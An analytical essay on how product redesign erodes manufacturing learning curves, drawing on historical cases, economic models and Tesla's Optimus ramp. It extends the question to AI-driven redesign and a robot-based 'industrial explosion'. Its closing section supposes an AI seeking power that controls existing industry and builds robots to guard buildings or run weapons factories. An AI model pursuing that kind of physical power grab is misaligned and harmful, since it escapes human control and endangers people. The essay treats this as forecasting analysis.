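How much learning a factory loses when it changes a design depends on the kind of change. Boeing made 1,549 changes to the B-17 while the labour needed to build each bomber fell by nearly 90%. Nuclear builders, however, seem to have carried almost no useful learning from one reactor model to the next.

The table compares the main cases. "Measured" means researchers used a maker's own output, labour or construction costs to estimate carry-over. "Inferred" means the figure or judgement comes from prices, yields or the overall trend in costs.

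| Case | What changed | What stayed fixed | Experience carried over | What happened to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Model T, 1908–27 | Bodies, materials, small parts | Basic mechanical layout | Unknown | Real price down about 70% by 1923 |
| Ford's switch to the Model A, 1927 | Almost every part, many machines, main site | Four-cylinder engine, moving lines | Unknown | Changeover cost about $200 million |
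| Texas Instruments calculators, 1970s | Chips and much of the product | Kinds of component | Unknown | Price down from $150 to under $10 |
| Ford B-24 bomber | Repeated military changes | Basic airframe | Unknown | Slow start, then about the same as other makers |
| Boeing B-17E to B-17G | 1,549 engineering changes | Basic airframe | Inferred: most | Labour down 89% |
| Memory chips, 1974–92 | Circuit and much of the process | Purpose of the chip | Inferred: 0 to 0.36, mostly near 0 | Cost per bit kept falling |
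| Intel's 1.0-micron process at new factories | Equipment and settings | Basic process | Inferred: low at first | Yields lagged for months |
| Nvidia GB200 to GB300 | Processors | Board layout and rack | Unknown | Undisclosed, but few reported problems |
| Components factory, new generations | Internal components | Size, purpose, many tests | Measured: 0.6 or more in the first year | Labour per unit down by over two-thirds |
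| Components factory, custom versions | Labels, tests, performance levels | Main product | Unknown | Output fell as versions multiplied |
| Lockheed L-1011-500 | Fuselage length, doors, galley | Most of the aircraft | Measured: 0.70 | First one took about 25% more labour |
| French reactors | Size, components, finally the whole design | Builder and reactor type | Measured, with American data: about 0 between models | Up 65% per kilowatt from first series to last |
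| Solar panels | Wafers, cells, materials | Silicon wafers behind glass | Unknown | Down 96% from 1980 to 2012 |
| Wind turbines | Rotor size, blades, bearings | Basic layout | Unknown | Fell for decades, then some makers had expensive faults |

Researchers have estimated how much experience carries over in only four of these cases, and the estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1. These estimates also predict costs poorly. Memory makers kept little of their experience between most generations, yet storage became far cheaper. Lockheed kept 70% of its experience, but its new version still took more labour. The amount of learning a design change loses therefore doesn't determine whether the change is worthwhile.

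Fourteen cases are too few to show which conditions matter, because several conditions usually changed together. Managers also chose most of these design changes, and probably avoided some that would have gone badly.

### How far a change reaches

Clark (1985), in *The interaction of design hierarchies and market concepts in technological evolution*, suggests why some design changes preserve a maker's knowledge and others destroy it. Designers' early choices determine which problems come up later. The choices therefore form a hierarchy, and Clark calls the one at the top a core concept.

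For the car engine, the core concept was the source of power. In 1900, steam, electricity and petrol were still competing. Petrol had largely won by 1902, and engineers then worked on ignition, cylinders and valves. If electric cars had won, engineers would have worked on batteries and motors instead, and knowing how to place a valve would have been useless.

Moving down the hierarchy means refining a choice the maker has already made, so existing knowledge becomes more valuable. Moving up means reopening an earlier choice, which, according to Clark, can "destroy the value of established commitments and competence".

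Clark gives no figures, but a hypothetical engine shows how quickly the loss can grow. Suppose its design consists of one core choice, four choices that depend on it, and five details under each of those four, making 25 choices that each account for an equal share of the work. Suppose also that when a change affects part of the work, only a tenth of the factory's experience with that part carries over. On an 80% learning curve, the affected work then costs about 110% more immediately after the change.

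Changing one detail affects 4% of the work and adds about 4% to the cost of the next engine. Changing one of the four middle choices also changes its five details, so it affects 24% of the work and adds 26%. Changing the core concept adds the full 110%.

The bomber and car cases fit this pattern. Most of Boeing's changes from the B-17E onwards altered details of a settled airframe, and Ford put its new bodies on an unchanged underbody. The earlier change from the B-17D to the B-17E was at a higher level of the design and made about three-quarters of the tools obsolete.

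But a minor design choice can still matter a lot to a factory. Utterback observes in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* that once a production process is highly integrated, even a minor change may require others in the process and the product. At one chip factory, the length of a cooling hose was enough to ruin production, though a hose is not a core design concept. McNerney and colleagues' model handles such cases better because it counts how many parts or production steps have to change together. To predict the loss of learning, a manufacturer would have to trace a change through both the design and the factory.

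### Whether the equipment can be reset

Like Abernathy, Utterback describes industries moving from flexible equipment and skilled workers to special-purpose machines. After a redesign, a young company should therefore mostly have to relearn how to make the product, while a mature one should mostly have to buy new machines.

Ford went through both stages, from the easy engine redesign of 1909 to the retooling of 1927. The learning-curve argument describes the retooling poorly, because a company can lose its machines and still keep much of its knowledge.

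Equipment can also help a manufacturer retain experience through a redesign. The components factory built what it had learned about testing into equipment that worked for several product generations, and solar manufacturers reused many of their PERC machines to make TOPCon cells. The benefit depends on whether the manufacturer can reset a machine for the new design, as General Motors often could, or has to scrap it.

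### Timing and grouping

A change costs least before volume production begins. Once production has started, the best time depends on what a change destroys.

Terwiesch and Xu's case for waiting until yields are high assumes that a given change destroys a fixed amount of knowledge.

If a change instead makes a fixed share of experience obsolete, delaying it can cost more. Suppose the first unit of a product costs 100 on an 80% learning curve, and half the experience carries over. A change after unit 10 sets the factory back five units and adds about 210 to the cost of the next 1,000 units. The same change after unit 1,000 sets it back 500 units and adds about 1,460. The cost of the next unit rises less in the second case, but relearning takes much longer.

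The assumption that a design change destroys a fixed share of learning seems more realistic for work such as fitting an aircraft's wiring. If a bundle of wires moves, workers can no longer use what they had learned about its old position, however much that was. Chip makers face the problem that Terwiesch and Xu describe, because a fault can spoil most of the output while yields are still low. So an aircraft maker should probably make unavoidable changes early in a production run, while a chip maker should make them before or after the ramp-up.

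Grouping changes reduces relearning most when the changes affect the same work. Workers may have to relearn a job ten times if engineers alter one instrument panel on ten occasions, but only once if all ten alterations arrive together. If the changes affect ten separate jobs, workers have as much to relearn either way, and grouping mainly reduces stoppages, new instructions and mixed-up parts.

It can also tempt engineers to make changes they would otherwise have skipped, as happened at the airframe plant in *Profit from the Learning Curve*.

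### Making old and new together

A factory that keeps making the old product while it starts the new one also keeps the people and equipment that hold its experience. At the components factory, most of the carry-over occurred while it was making both products.

But making two generations together doesn't guarantee that experience will carry over. Each memory chip generation sold for three to five years and a new one arrived about every three years, so they overlapped too, yet Irwin and Klenow found little carry-over between most of them. The generations at the components factory shared tests, shapes and many production steps, whereas each memory chip generation needed its own masks and process.

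Other research that Egelman and colleagues review also suggests that the products or tasks must be related for variety to help learning. Variety among related products sped up learning at the Royal Dutch Mail, and software teams learned more from working on related systems.

### Why a fixed design stops paying

*Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* (Young, 1993) explains why a company or a whole economy eventually has to change designs despite the cost. Young argues that practice with any one product can teach only a limited amount. New products offer more to learn, but they usually start out worse than the mature products they will replace.

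Young gives the example of steamships, which in the mid-nineteenth century were slower, less reliable and more expensive than sailing ships on long voyages, partly because they had to carry so much coal. They did not become better than sailing ships on every route until the mid-1880s, after decades of improvements to their engines and metals.

The model lines up all possible products in order of sophistication, s. T marks how far society's learning has reached. Workers have mastered every product up to T, and the labour needed for one unit is:

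labour = a × e^(−s) for a mastered product

labour = a × e^(s − 2T) for a product beyond T

Here a is a constant. Among mastered products, the more sophisticated ones take less labour. Beyond T, more sophisticated products take more labour because workers have more left to learn about them.

Suppose the most advanced product that workers have mastered takes 100 hours to make. A product one step beyond it takes 272 hours at first and 37 once mastered. A product two steps beyond it takes 739 hours at first and 14 once mastered. In both cases, the new product matches the old one's 100 hours when learning has covered half the distance to the new product.

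T rises only while people work on products they haven't yet mastered. If a society froze all its designs, learning would stop once workers had mastered them.

In the model, learning also limits what faster invention can achieve. If inventing is cheap, new designs get so far ahead of production experience that the newest ones cost too much to make, and inventors wait for experience to catch up before using their patents. Young compares this to Charles Babbage's mechanical computer of about 1832, which needed more precise parts than British craftsmen could make.

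In that situation, half the production workforce makes unmastered products, and growth depends on how fast those workers learn. A subsidy for invention doesn't raise the long-run growth rate. If a tenth of all workers did research, making invention free would raise growth by only about 11%, and only because the researchers could move into production.

The evidence that learning runs out is mixed. Young cites a study of British steel rails that found no significant learning in the last 25 years of a 50-year period. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, agree that gains from any one process are probably limited, though they can be huge. At the components factory, however, an apparent slowdown in learning disappeared once researchers accounted for custom versions.

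Young's limit applies only to knowledge that people pick up as a by-product of production. Young treats deliberate efforts to acquire knowledge as much like research. Much of the improvement at Ford, Boeing and Intel came from deliberate work by engineers and managers, so a fixed product could keep getting cheaper for longer than the limit implies.

The model also assumes that experience with one unmastered product helps equally with all the others. The memory chip and reactor data contradict this. In Young's model, new products are expensive because nobody has learned to make them yet, whereas Abernathy and Wayne worried about losing the knowledge a factory had already built up.

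### When an expert should refuse a better design

Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, model the expertise a producer loses by switching technologies. A producer learns how best to use a technology by using it, and each technology has a maximum productivity. Switching to a better one raises that maximum but makes some of the producer's expertise obsolete, and a bigger leap makes more of it obsolete. Switching may therefore benefit a beginner but not an expert.

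Suppose an old machine can make at most 100 units a month. An expert reaches that limit, while a beginner makes 70. A new machine can make 110, but so little skill carries over that everyone starts at 70% of its limit, or 77 units, and the shortfall halves each month.

In the first month, the beginner gains seven units and the expert loses 23. By the third month both could be making about 102 units with the new machine, but the expert would need until the seventh month to make up the earlier losses. If an even better machine arrives every six months, and each switch means starting at 70% again, the expert always switches before making up the losses.

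If only the beginner switches, the beginner overtakes the expert in the third month. Jovanovic and Nyarko use this to explain how a less skilled producer can get ahead and keep growing while the leader stays with a technology that offers no further improvement.

The 64K memory chip may be an example, since newcomers entered the market while some established makers left. Ford's decision to keep making the Model T for so long looks similar, but Henry Ford's attachment to the car and the cost of new machinery also explain it.

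Refusing forever to switch is harder to justify than refusing once. In the example, the new machine eventually makes ten more units every month, so an expert who expects to use it for years should switch, unless they place very little value on later output. Unlike the single producer in the model, a company can also leave its experts on the old product and have other workers start the new one, as Boeing did when it put mass production of the B-29 in other plants.

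### What buyers will pay for

According to Utterback, buyers early in an industry's life pay high prices for a product that does something new, even if it is crude and unreliable. Profit margins shrink once makers compete mainly on price.

The same loss of learning is therefore easier to afford early on. On an 80% curve, losing half the accumulated experience raises unit cost by 25%. To keep the same profit per unit, the maker would have to raise its price by 5% if production costs were 20% of the price, and by 20% if they were 80% of the price.

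Nvidia's customers buy computing power, so a large gain in performance can pay for an expensive start to production. Black & Decker's customers wanted much the same drill every year, so the company gained more by making it cheaply. Performance mattered most to the Army, because a bomber without enough guns might be shot down.

Buyers' wants can also change while the technology stays much the same, which is a risk for a company that freezes its design. Clark argues that growing demand for comfortable cars in the 1920s reopened design questions that the Model T had seemed to settle. Engineers knew the principles behind semi-automatic gearboxes by 1920, but carmakers introduced these gearboxes only in the 1930s, when more drivers wanted a car that was easy to operate.

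### Which version of the claim survives

Costs fell steeply at Boeing and at the components factory while their products kept changing, so learning does not require a frozen design. Frozen designs are also unusual. Egelman and colleagues cite figures showing that companies with several products account for 87% of American output, and that more than half of American companies alter their range every five years. However, they add that most studies of learning follow a few products with minor variations. Typical learning rates may therefore be too optimistic for a company that changes its products more often.

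In each case where costs fell through repeated redesign, something important also stayed the same, such as an airframe, a set of tests or the basic way of making a solar cell. This supports a weaker claim, that the learning lost in a design change depends on how much of the work the change alters and how much experience carries over. A factory can lose almost none or almost all of what it has learned about a product. This loss is separate from the change's benefits. When Ford simplified the Model T's axle housing, workers had to learn a new part, but the part was easier to make.

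The weaker claim is easy to defend after the fact, since almost any result fits some level of carry-over. It is useful only if the estimator commits to a figure in advance. Suppose an estimator expects half the experience to carry over on an 80% curve, and so predicts that the next unit will cost 25% more if the new design is as hard to build as the old one. If it costs only 5% more, about 86% carried over, and the estimator should expect less disruption from the next change of that kind. A maker that records its predictions and results will learn more about its own products than it would by borrowing a carry-over figure from aircraft or memory chips.

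## Would an AI that keeps improving designs lose production learning?

If an AI finished a better design every week and a company built every version, the factory might never get beyond ramp-up, and its products would be well designed but expensive to make.

But a company doesn't have to build every design. An AI could hold back most of its designs, reuse old tools, or solve some production problems before production began. The evidence on these remedies comes from human engineers and much weaker AI, so it is uncertain how well they would work.

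### Why constant redesign could keep costs high

An AI that designs faster doesn't directly speed up the other steps in bringing out a new version. Toolmakers still have to cut new dies, suppliers have to adjust their own lines, and workers or robots have to assemble parts they haven't handled before.

Some faults also appear only when many units are built. Suppose a new gear cracks in one robot out of every 10,000. A maker that tests 100 prototypes has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault, and it would need to build about 30,000 robots for a 95% chance. If it redesigns the gear every 1,000 robots, it has less than a 10% chance of seeing the fault before it replaces the gear, and the new gear may have a fault of its own.

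Other faults appear only after long use, as in Siemens Gamesa's wind turbines. Engineers can speed up wear in a laboratory by running parts harder, but they first need some idea of how the parts will fail.

### Tesla's Optimus robot

Humanoid robots are a useful test case because an AI could use them for physical work, including building more robots. Tesla began making its Optimus robot on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, in 2026.

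*Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the speed of a production ramp is "inversely proportionate to how many new parts and steps there are". Almost everything in Optimus was new, so he expected early output to be very slow. Taken literally, the rule means that halving the number of new parts and steps doubles the speed of the ramp. This is one manager's rule of thumb, but it agrees with the evidence that experience carries over best when much of the work stays the same.

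Tesla had fallen behind schedule even with a more familiar product. It planned to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017 but did not reach that rate until the following summer.

Optimus has roughly 10,000 unique parts, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk shuts down ‘4D chess’ theory on Tesla Optimus production*. Musk told investors that the robot had no existing supply chain, The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled* reports.

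The best figures for actual output come from the news site The Information, relayed in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). The site reported that Tesla went from making a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August. Tesla's managers wanted a line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Meanwhile, parts arrived misaligned on the assembly line, and suppliers couldn't maintain quality at higher volumes.

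Tesla's third-quarter report left out the number of robots built, according to 易 (2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). But Tesla is very unlikely to have met its 2026 target of 50,000 to 100,000 robots, because even 1,000 a week from August to December would total only about 22,000.

In October, Musk said it would take at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week because parts of the design were still changing. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) names the hand and some custom gears as the hardest parts. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant use. Most of the other electromechanical design was stabilizing. In December, *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes) reported that Musk expected large-scale production around the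 end of 2027.

Tesla also expects to keep replacing the robot. Musk said in January that the company drops old versions as it develops new ones, according to Electrek (2026). The V3 robots it was building in the autumn were not the version it planned to sell. If Tesla brought out a new design every year, the effect would depend on how many robots it made between changes. At 400 robots a week, each design would have a run of about 20,000. At 20,000 a week, the run would be about a million, and the factory would be far down the learning curve before each change.

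Optimus is only weak evidence for the argument about design changes. A company's first humanoid robot would be slow to ramp up even if its design never changed, because the factory starts with so little relevant experience. Weekly output rose roughly tenfold in a few months while engineers were still changing the design. Tesla also had another reason to go slowly, since its robots could not yet handle general tasks and a million of them would have been of little use.

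### An illustration with a hundred designs

An invented example shows what repeated redesign could do to costs. A factory on an 80% learning curve makes 100,000 units, and its first unit costs 100. It changes the design every 1,000 units, and half its experience carries over each time. For now, assume every design is equally hard to build.

After the first run the factory has 1,000 units of useful experience. The first change cuts this to 500, and the second run raises it to 1,500. The next change cuts it to 750, and the third run raises it to 1,750. The total gets closer and closer to 2,000 but never passes it, because at 2,000 each change would destroy exactly the 1,000 units of experience that the next run adds. If N is the number of units between changes and c is the carry-over, experience levels off at:

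useful experience = N ÷ (1 − c)

The cost of the last unit before each change therefore settles near 8.7. If the factory had kept its first design, its 100,000th unit would have cost 2.5, so constant redesign makes the final unit about 3.5 times as expensive.

Suppose the new designs are also cheaper to build. If each of the factory's 99 changes cuts cost by about 1.3%, the savings compound, and the last unit costs the same as it would have if the design had been frozen.

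| Experience carried over at each change | Useful experience levels off at | Cost at the end of a run | Average cost during a run | Saving per change that matches the freeze by unit 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1,111 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 1.5% |
| Half | 2,000 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 1.3% |
| Nine-tenths | 10,000 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.7% |

The costs in the table exclude any savings from better designs. The required saving is small in every row, so an AI that can find many small improvements may be able to achieve it.

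But even if the redesigning factory matches the cost of the last unit, it has paid more for the earlier ones. If each change saves 1.3%, it spends about 53% more on all 100,000 units than the factory with the frozen design. To spend the same in total, it needs to save about 2.5% per change. Its last unit then costs only 0.7, so it would be well ahead if production continued.

More frequent design changes have to save more in total to be worthwhile. If the design changes every 100 units, each change has to save only 0.2% for the last unit to cost as little as it would under a frozen design. But ten such changes happen in every 1,000 units, and together they have to save 2.0%, instead of the 1.3% required when changes are less frequent.

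The example also leaves out retooling time. A factory running day and night at 20,000 robots a week makes 1,000 in about eight hours. If it stopped for a day to retool after each batch of 1,000, it would be idle about three-quarters of the time.

The example's largest omission may be where the savings come from. It takes each 1.3% saving as given, but engineers often learn how to improve a product by having trouble making it, as Ford's engineers did with the Model T's axle housing. A factory that drops every design before its problems appear could run out of good ideas for the next one. This matters less where improvements come mainly from research, as they did for solar cells.

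### What an AI could do to avoid the loss

The simplest remedy is to design quickly but change production slowly, using block changes with very long blocks. Suppose an AI improves a robot every week for a year while the factory keeps building the first version. The factory can then switch directly to the latest design, which includes the earlier improvements, and relearn once instead of 52 times.

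Customers wait longer for improvements under this plan, and a rival might offer them sooner. Competition among companies with equally good AI designers could push them all to change their products more often than would minimize costs. An AI that controlled its own factories and used the robots itself would face less of this pressure.

An AI could also look for the best design that the existing machines can make. Human engineers already do this, as when Nvidia kept its older circuit board for the GB300, but an AI could check far more designs against the limits of each tool and supplier. Sometimes the best product still needs new tools, and there may be few suitable tools to reuse for a part as new as a robot's hand.

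Sharing lessons between factories could help even more. Suppose ten factories on an 80% curve have each made 1,000 units of the same product. If none learns from the others, the next unit at each factory costs 10.8% as much as the first. If they share everything they learn, each works as if it had made 10,000 units, and the next one costs 5.2% as much as the first. An AI could send a new machine setting to every factory within minutes.

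Robots would make this easier. A worker's speed at fitting a part comes from that worker's own practice, but a company can copy a robot's learned movement to every robot with the same hardware. The factories would still have to be nearly identical, as Intel's were under Copy Exactly.

### Learning before production

A good enough simulation would let an AI make its mistakes before the factory made anything. Gary Pisano's research on drug makers in the 1990s shows when such preparation works. He compared 23 projects to develop production processes for new drugs, some made by chemical synthesis and others by biotechnology, which uses living cells.

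Chemical projects that did more laboratory research before moving to a factory tended to finish development faster. This was not true in biotechnology, where companies did better by starting work in the production plant early. Chemists understood their reactions well enough to predict from a small batch how a large one would behave. Biotechnologists had much less theory to rely on, and cells that grow well in a flask may behave differently in a large tank.

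With only 23 projects, other differences between the companies could have affected the result, and biotechnologists know much more now. But the explanation is plausible, and it applies to simulation too, because a simulation can only predict what its makers understand well enough to model. An AI could probably simulate the movement of a robot's arm accurately, but it would have more trouble predicting how a soft fingertip wears or how parts from a new supplier will vary.

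A more capable AI could also improve the underlying theory, and so use computation to solve some problems that would otherwise be solved in the factory. It would still need measurements to test the theory, and some of the best would come from production.

*特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Tesla's Optimus robots learn tasks first from human data and then by practising in simulation and in the real world. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for this training because, while its cars already collect data, it has no such fleet of robots. Teaching a robot to work is a different problem from teaching a factory to build it, but the plan shows that a company heavily committed to AI still expects to need thousands of physical robots for training.

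### What happened when American factories adopted AI

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used surveys covering 2017 and 2021 to study tens of thousands of American manufacturing businesses. They counted a system as AI if it could learn about its surroundings and make predictions, recommendations or decisions. One example is software that learns to find defects in pictures of finished products.

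Factories that used more AI were at first less productive. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the inputs a factory uses. McElheran and colleagues then used a method meant to separate the effect of AI from other differences between factories that adopt it and those that don't. They estimated a productivity loss of about 44%, but only for businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the right skills. They warn against applying this figure to companies that were already well prepared.

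Some of the loss looks like lost production learning. At older factories, about half of it was associated with dropping management practices that had previously raised productivity. Stocks of half-finished goods also rose, which suggests that work was flowing less smoothly. An AI could therefore cause a factory to lose some of its production learning by changing how the factory runs, even if the product stayed the same.

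The early adopters that survived went on to grow faster on average. Among younger factories, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use went with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Some evidence also suggested that companies shared the benefits internally, as factories that did not use AI had about 40% higher labour productivity if they belonged to a company that used it elsewhere. The lessons may have spread between factories, but the company might also have moved work or equipment.

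The surveys measured AI use before the rise of large language models, as McElheran and colleagues note in an earlier draft, so the study is better evidence about how factories cope with a new technology than about what current AI can do. The newest case, Optimus, doesn't answer the question either, because its output figures don't separate AI's help with production from the work of Tesla's human engineers.

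### Experience curves for robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) tries to estimate how fast production could grow once AI and robots can do all physical work. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls the paper a rough research note. In an "industrial explosion", robots build factories that make more robots, which build more factories.

Forethought expects AI to begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then gradually replace the workers. Very small machines might come later and reproduce even faster.

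It estimates in two ways how long the robot population would take to double for the first time. The plant and equipment in American manufacturing are worth about twice what the sector adds in value each year, so they could reproduce themselves in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. The second estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Adding the cost of quickly building new factories raises the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human planning lowers it to about a year or less.

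Later doublings of the robot population would be faster if robots became cheaper to make. Forethought assumes that halving the cost of a robot doubles the population's growth rate. It found no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so it used curves for other products. The cost of computer hardware and similar goods halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production, and the cost of energy technologies halved after 2 to 10. On an 80% curve, cost halves after about three doublings. Forethought concludes that the robot population would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

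Because these are experience curves, they already include the effects of past redesigns. If a forecast of robot costs uses them and also subtracts the learning lost in ordinary design changes, it counts that loss twice. But the curves reflect redesign at a human pace. An AI might gain more from better designs than human engineers did, or lose more by changing them too often.

The curves may also overstate how much production lowers costs, since Lafond and colleagues attributed only about half of the fall in American wartime costs to experience. If the same were true of robots on an 80% curve, experience alone would take about six doublings of cumulative production to halve the cost. If production grew faster, outside improvements would lower costs less during each doubling, unless AI sped those up too.

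Forethought takes its figures for the whole economy and for computer chips from Bloom and colleagues' study of how research becomes less productive. Those figures relate progress to research effort, so they are a poor guide to how costs respond to factory output.

### Would a more intelligent AI learn faster from each unit?

A reader of Forethought's note suggested that a superintelligent AI should need fewer doublings to halve a product's cost, because it could learn more from each experiment. That would make the learning curve steeper.

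One of the note's authors expected a one-time gain instead. If an AI learned ten times as much from each unit as a human company does, it would learn as much from its first 1,000 units as the company would from 10,000. On an 80% curve, its costs would be 52% lower at any given cumulative output, and each doubling of that output would still cut them by 20%.

The author objected that a permanently steeper curve would make the AI's advantage per unit keep growing, which the author saw no reason to expect. If an AI were on a 70% curve and a human company on an 80% curve, the company would need about 62 times as much experience to match the AI's costs once the AI had made 1,000 units. Once the AI had made a million, the company would need about 3,900 times as much.

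The reader replied that it could grow very large when one side understands a problem and the other relies on trial and error. Modern engineers can calculate the strength of a rope bridge and get it right the first time, while builders who don't know physics might fail many times. The two also discussed whether more capable designers would have a higher ceiling for improvement. Ten-year-olds running a robot factory might stop improving long before skilled engineers did, and human engineers might stop before an AI. The author accepted that this could happen and that a series of one-time gains might look like a steeper curve for a while.

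In the hundred-design example, both possibilities lower the cost of constant redesign, but only the steeper learning curve makes redesign more expensive relative to a frozen design. If an AI learns ten times as much from every unit, its cost with constant redesign settles at 4.1 instead of 8.7. A frozen design would then cost 1.2 instead of 2.5, so redesign is still about 3.5 times as expensive. On a 70% curve, cost with redesign settles at 2.0, which is lower than a human company would reach with a frozen design but about 7.5 times what the AI would reach by freezing its own.

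If an AI could keep finding cheaper ways to make the same product, freezing the design would stay worthwhile for longer. But the AI might also keep finding better products after human designers had run out of ideas, which would favour changing the design.

### How fast an AI could gain physical power

The hundred-design example assumed that every run was the same length. In an industrial explosion, output would keep growing, so losing experience would matter much less.

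Suppose an AI changes the robot's design each time the total number built doubles, so each run is as long as all the earlier runs combined. Even if no experience carries over, the factories end each run only one doubling behind where they would be with a frozen design. On an 80% curve, their unit cost at that point is 25% higher. The average cost over the run is 67% higher, because the early units are more expensive. If half the experience carries over at each change, the average is 23% higher.

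This 23% extra cost doesn't grow from one run to the next, while savings from better designs accumulate. If each new design is 5% cheaper to build, the savings outweigh the extra cost by the fifth change.

Changing the design too often is still expensive. If production doubles every year, the AI introduces a new design every week, and half the experience carries over each time, the average robot costs about 3.6 times as much as it would if the design were frozen, before counting any savings from better designs. The AI would do better to save up its improvements and introduce several at once.

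Forethought's assumptions give a rough estimate of how long redesign would delay growth. Suppose the first doubling of the robot population takes a year, and every three doublings halve both the cost of a robot and the time needed for the next doubling. With a frozen design, the population grows about a thousandfold in 4.4 years. This takes about 5.4 years if the AI changes the design once per doubling and keeps half its experience each time, and about 7.3 years if it keeps none. Without any learning, it would take ten years. These figures ignore retooling and shortages, but they suggest that sensible redesign would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most.

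Growth would also make retooling easier. When the number of factories doubles, half of them are new, so the AI could make the new design in the new factories and leave the old ones unchanged. Following Abernathy and Wayne's advice to separate old and new products would cost much less here, because the AI needs the extra factories anyway.

There are good reasons to expect slower growth than this. Tesla needs all of Musk's 10,000 parts to finish a robot, so a shortage of any one can delay production. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build, and solar panels have to run for a while before they generate as much energy as was used to make them. Rare faults would also matter more if millions of robots shared the same design. An AI that expanded production quickly might build many robots before discovering that their hands wear out.

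There are also reasons to expect faster growth. An AI could start with the world's existing factories and workers instead of waiting for robots to build everything. Forethought suggests that doublings might eventually take days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Some readers thought this estimate was too cautious, because a superintelligent AI might design machines that reproduce faster than animals.

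An AI seeking power might also care less about cost than a company does. Expensive robots could still guard a building or operate a weapons factory. From 1940 to 1944 the United States doubled its output of military aircraft about once a year on average, despite constant design changes. It could do this partly because it drew workers, machines and managers from a large civilian economy. An AI that controlled existing industry would have the same advantage at first, but it would have to build new capacity once it had converted the existing factories.
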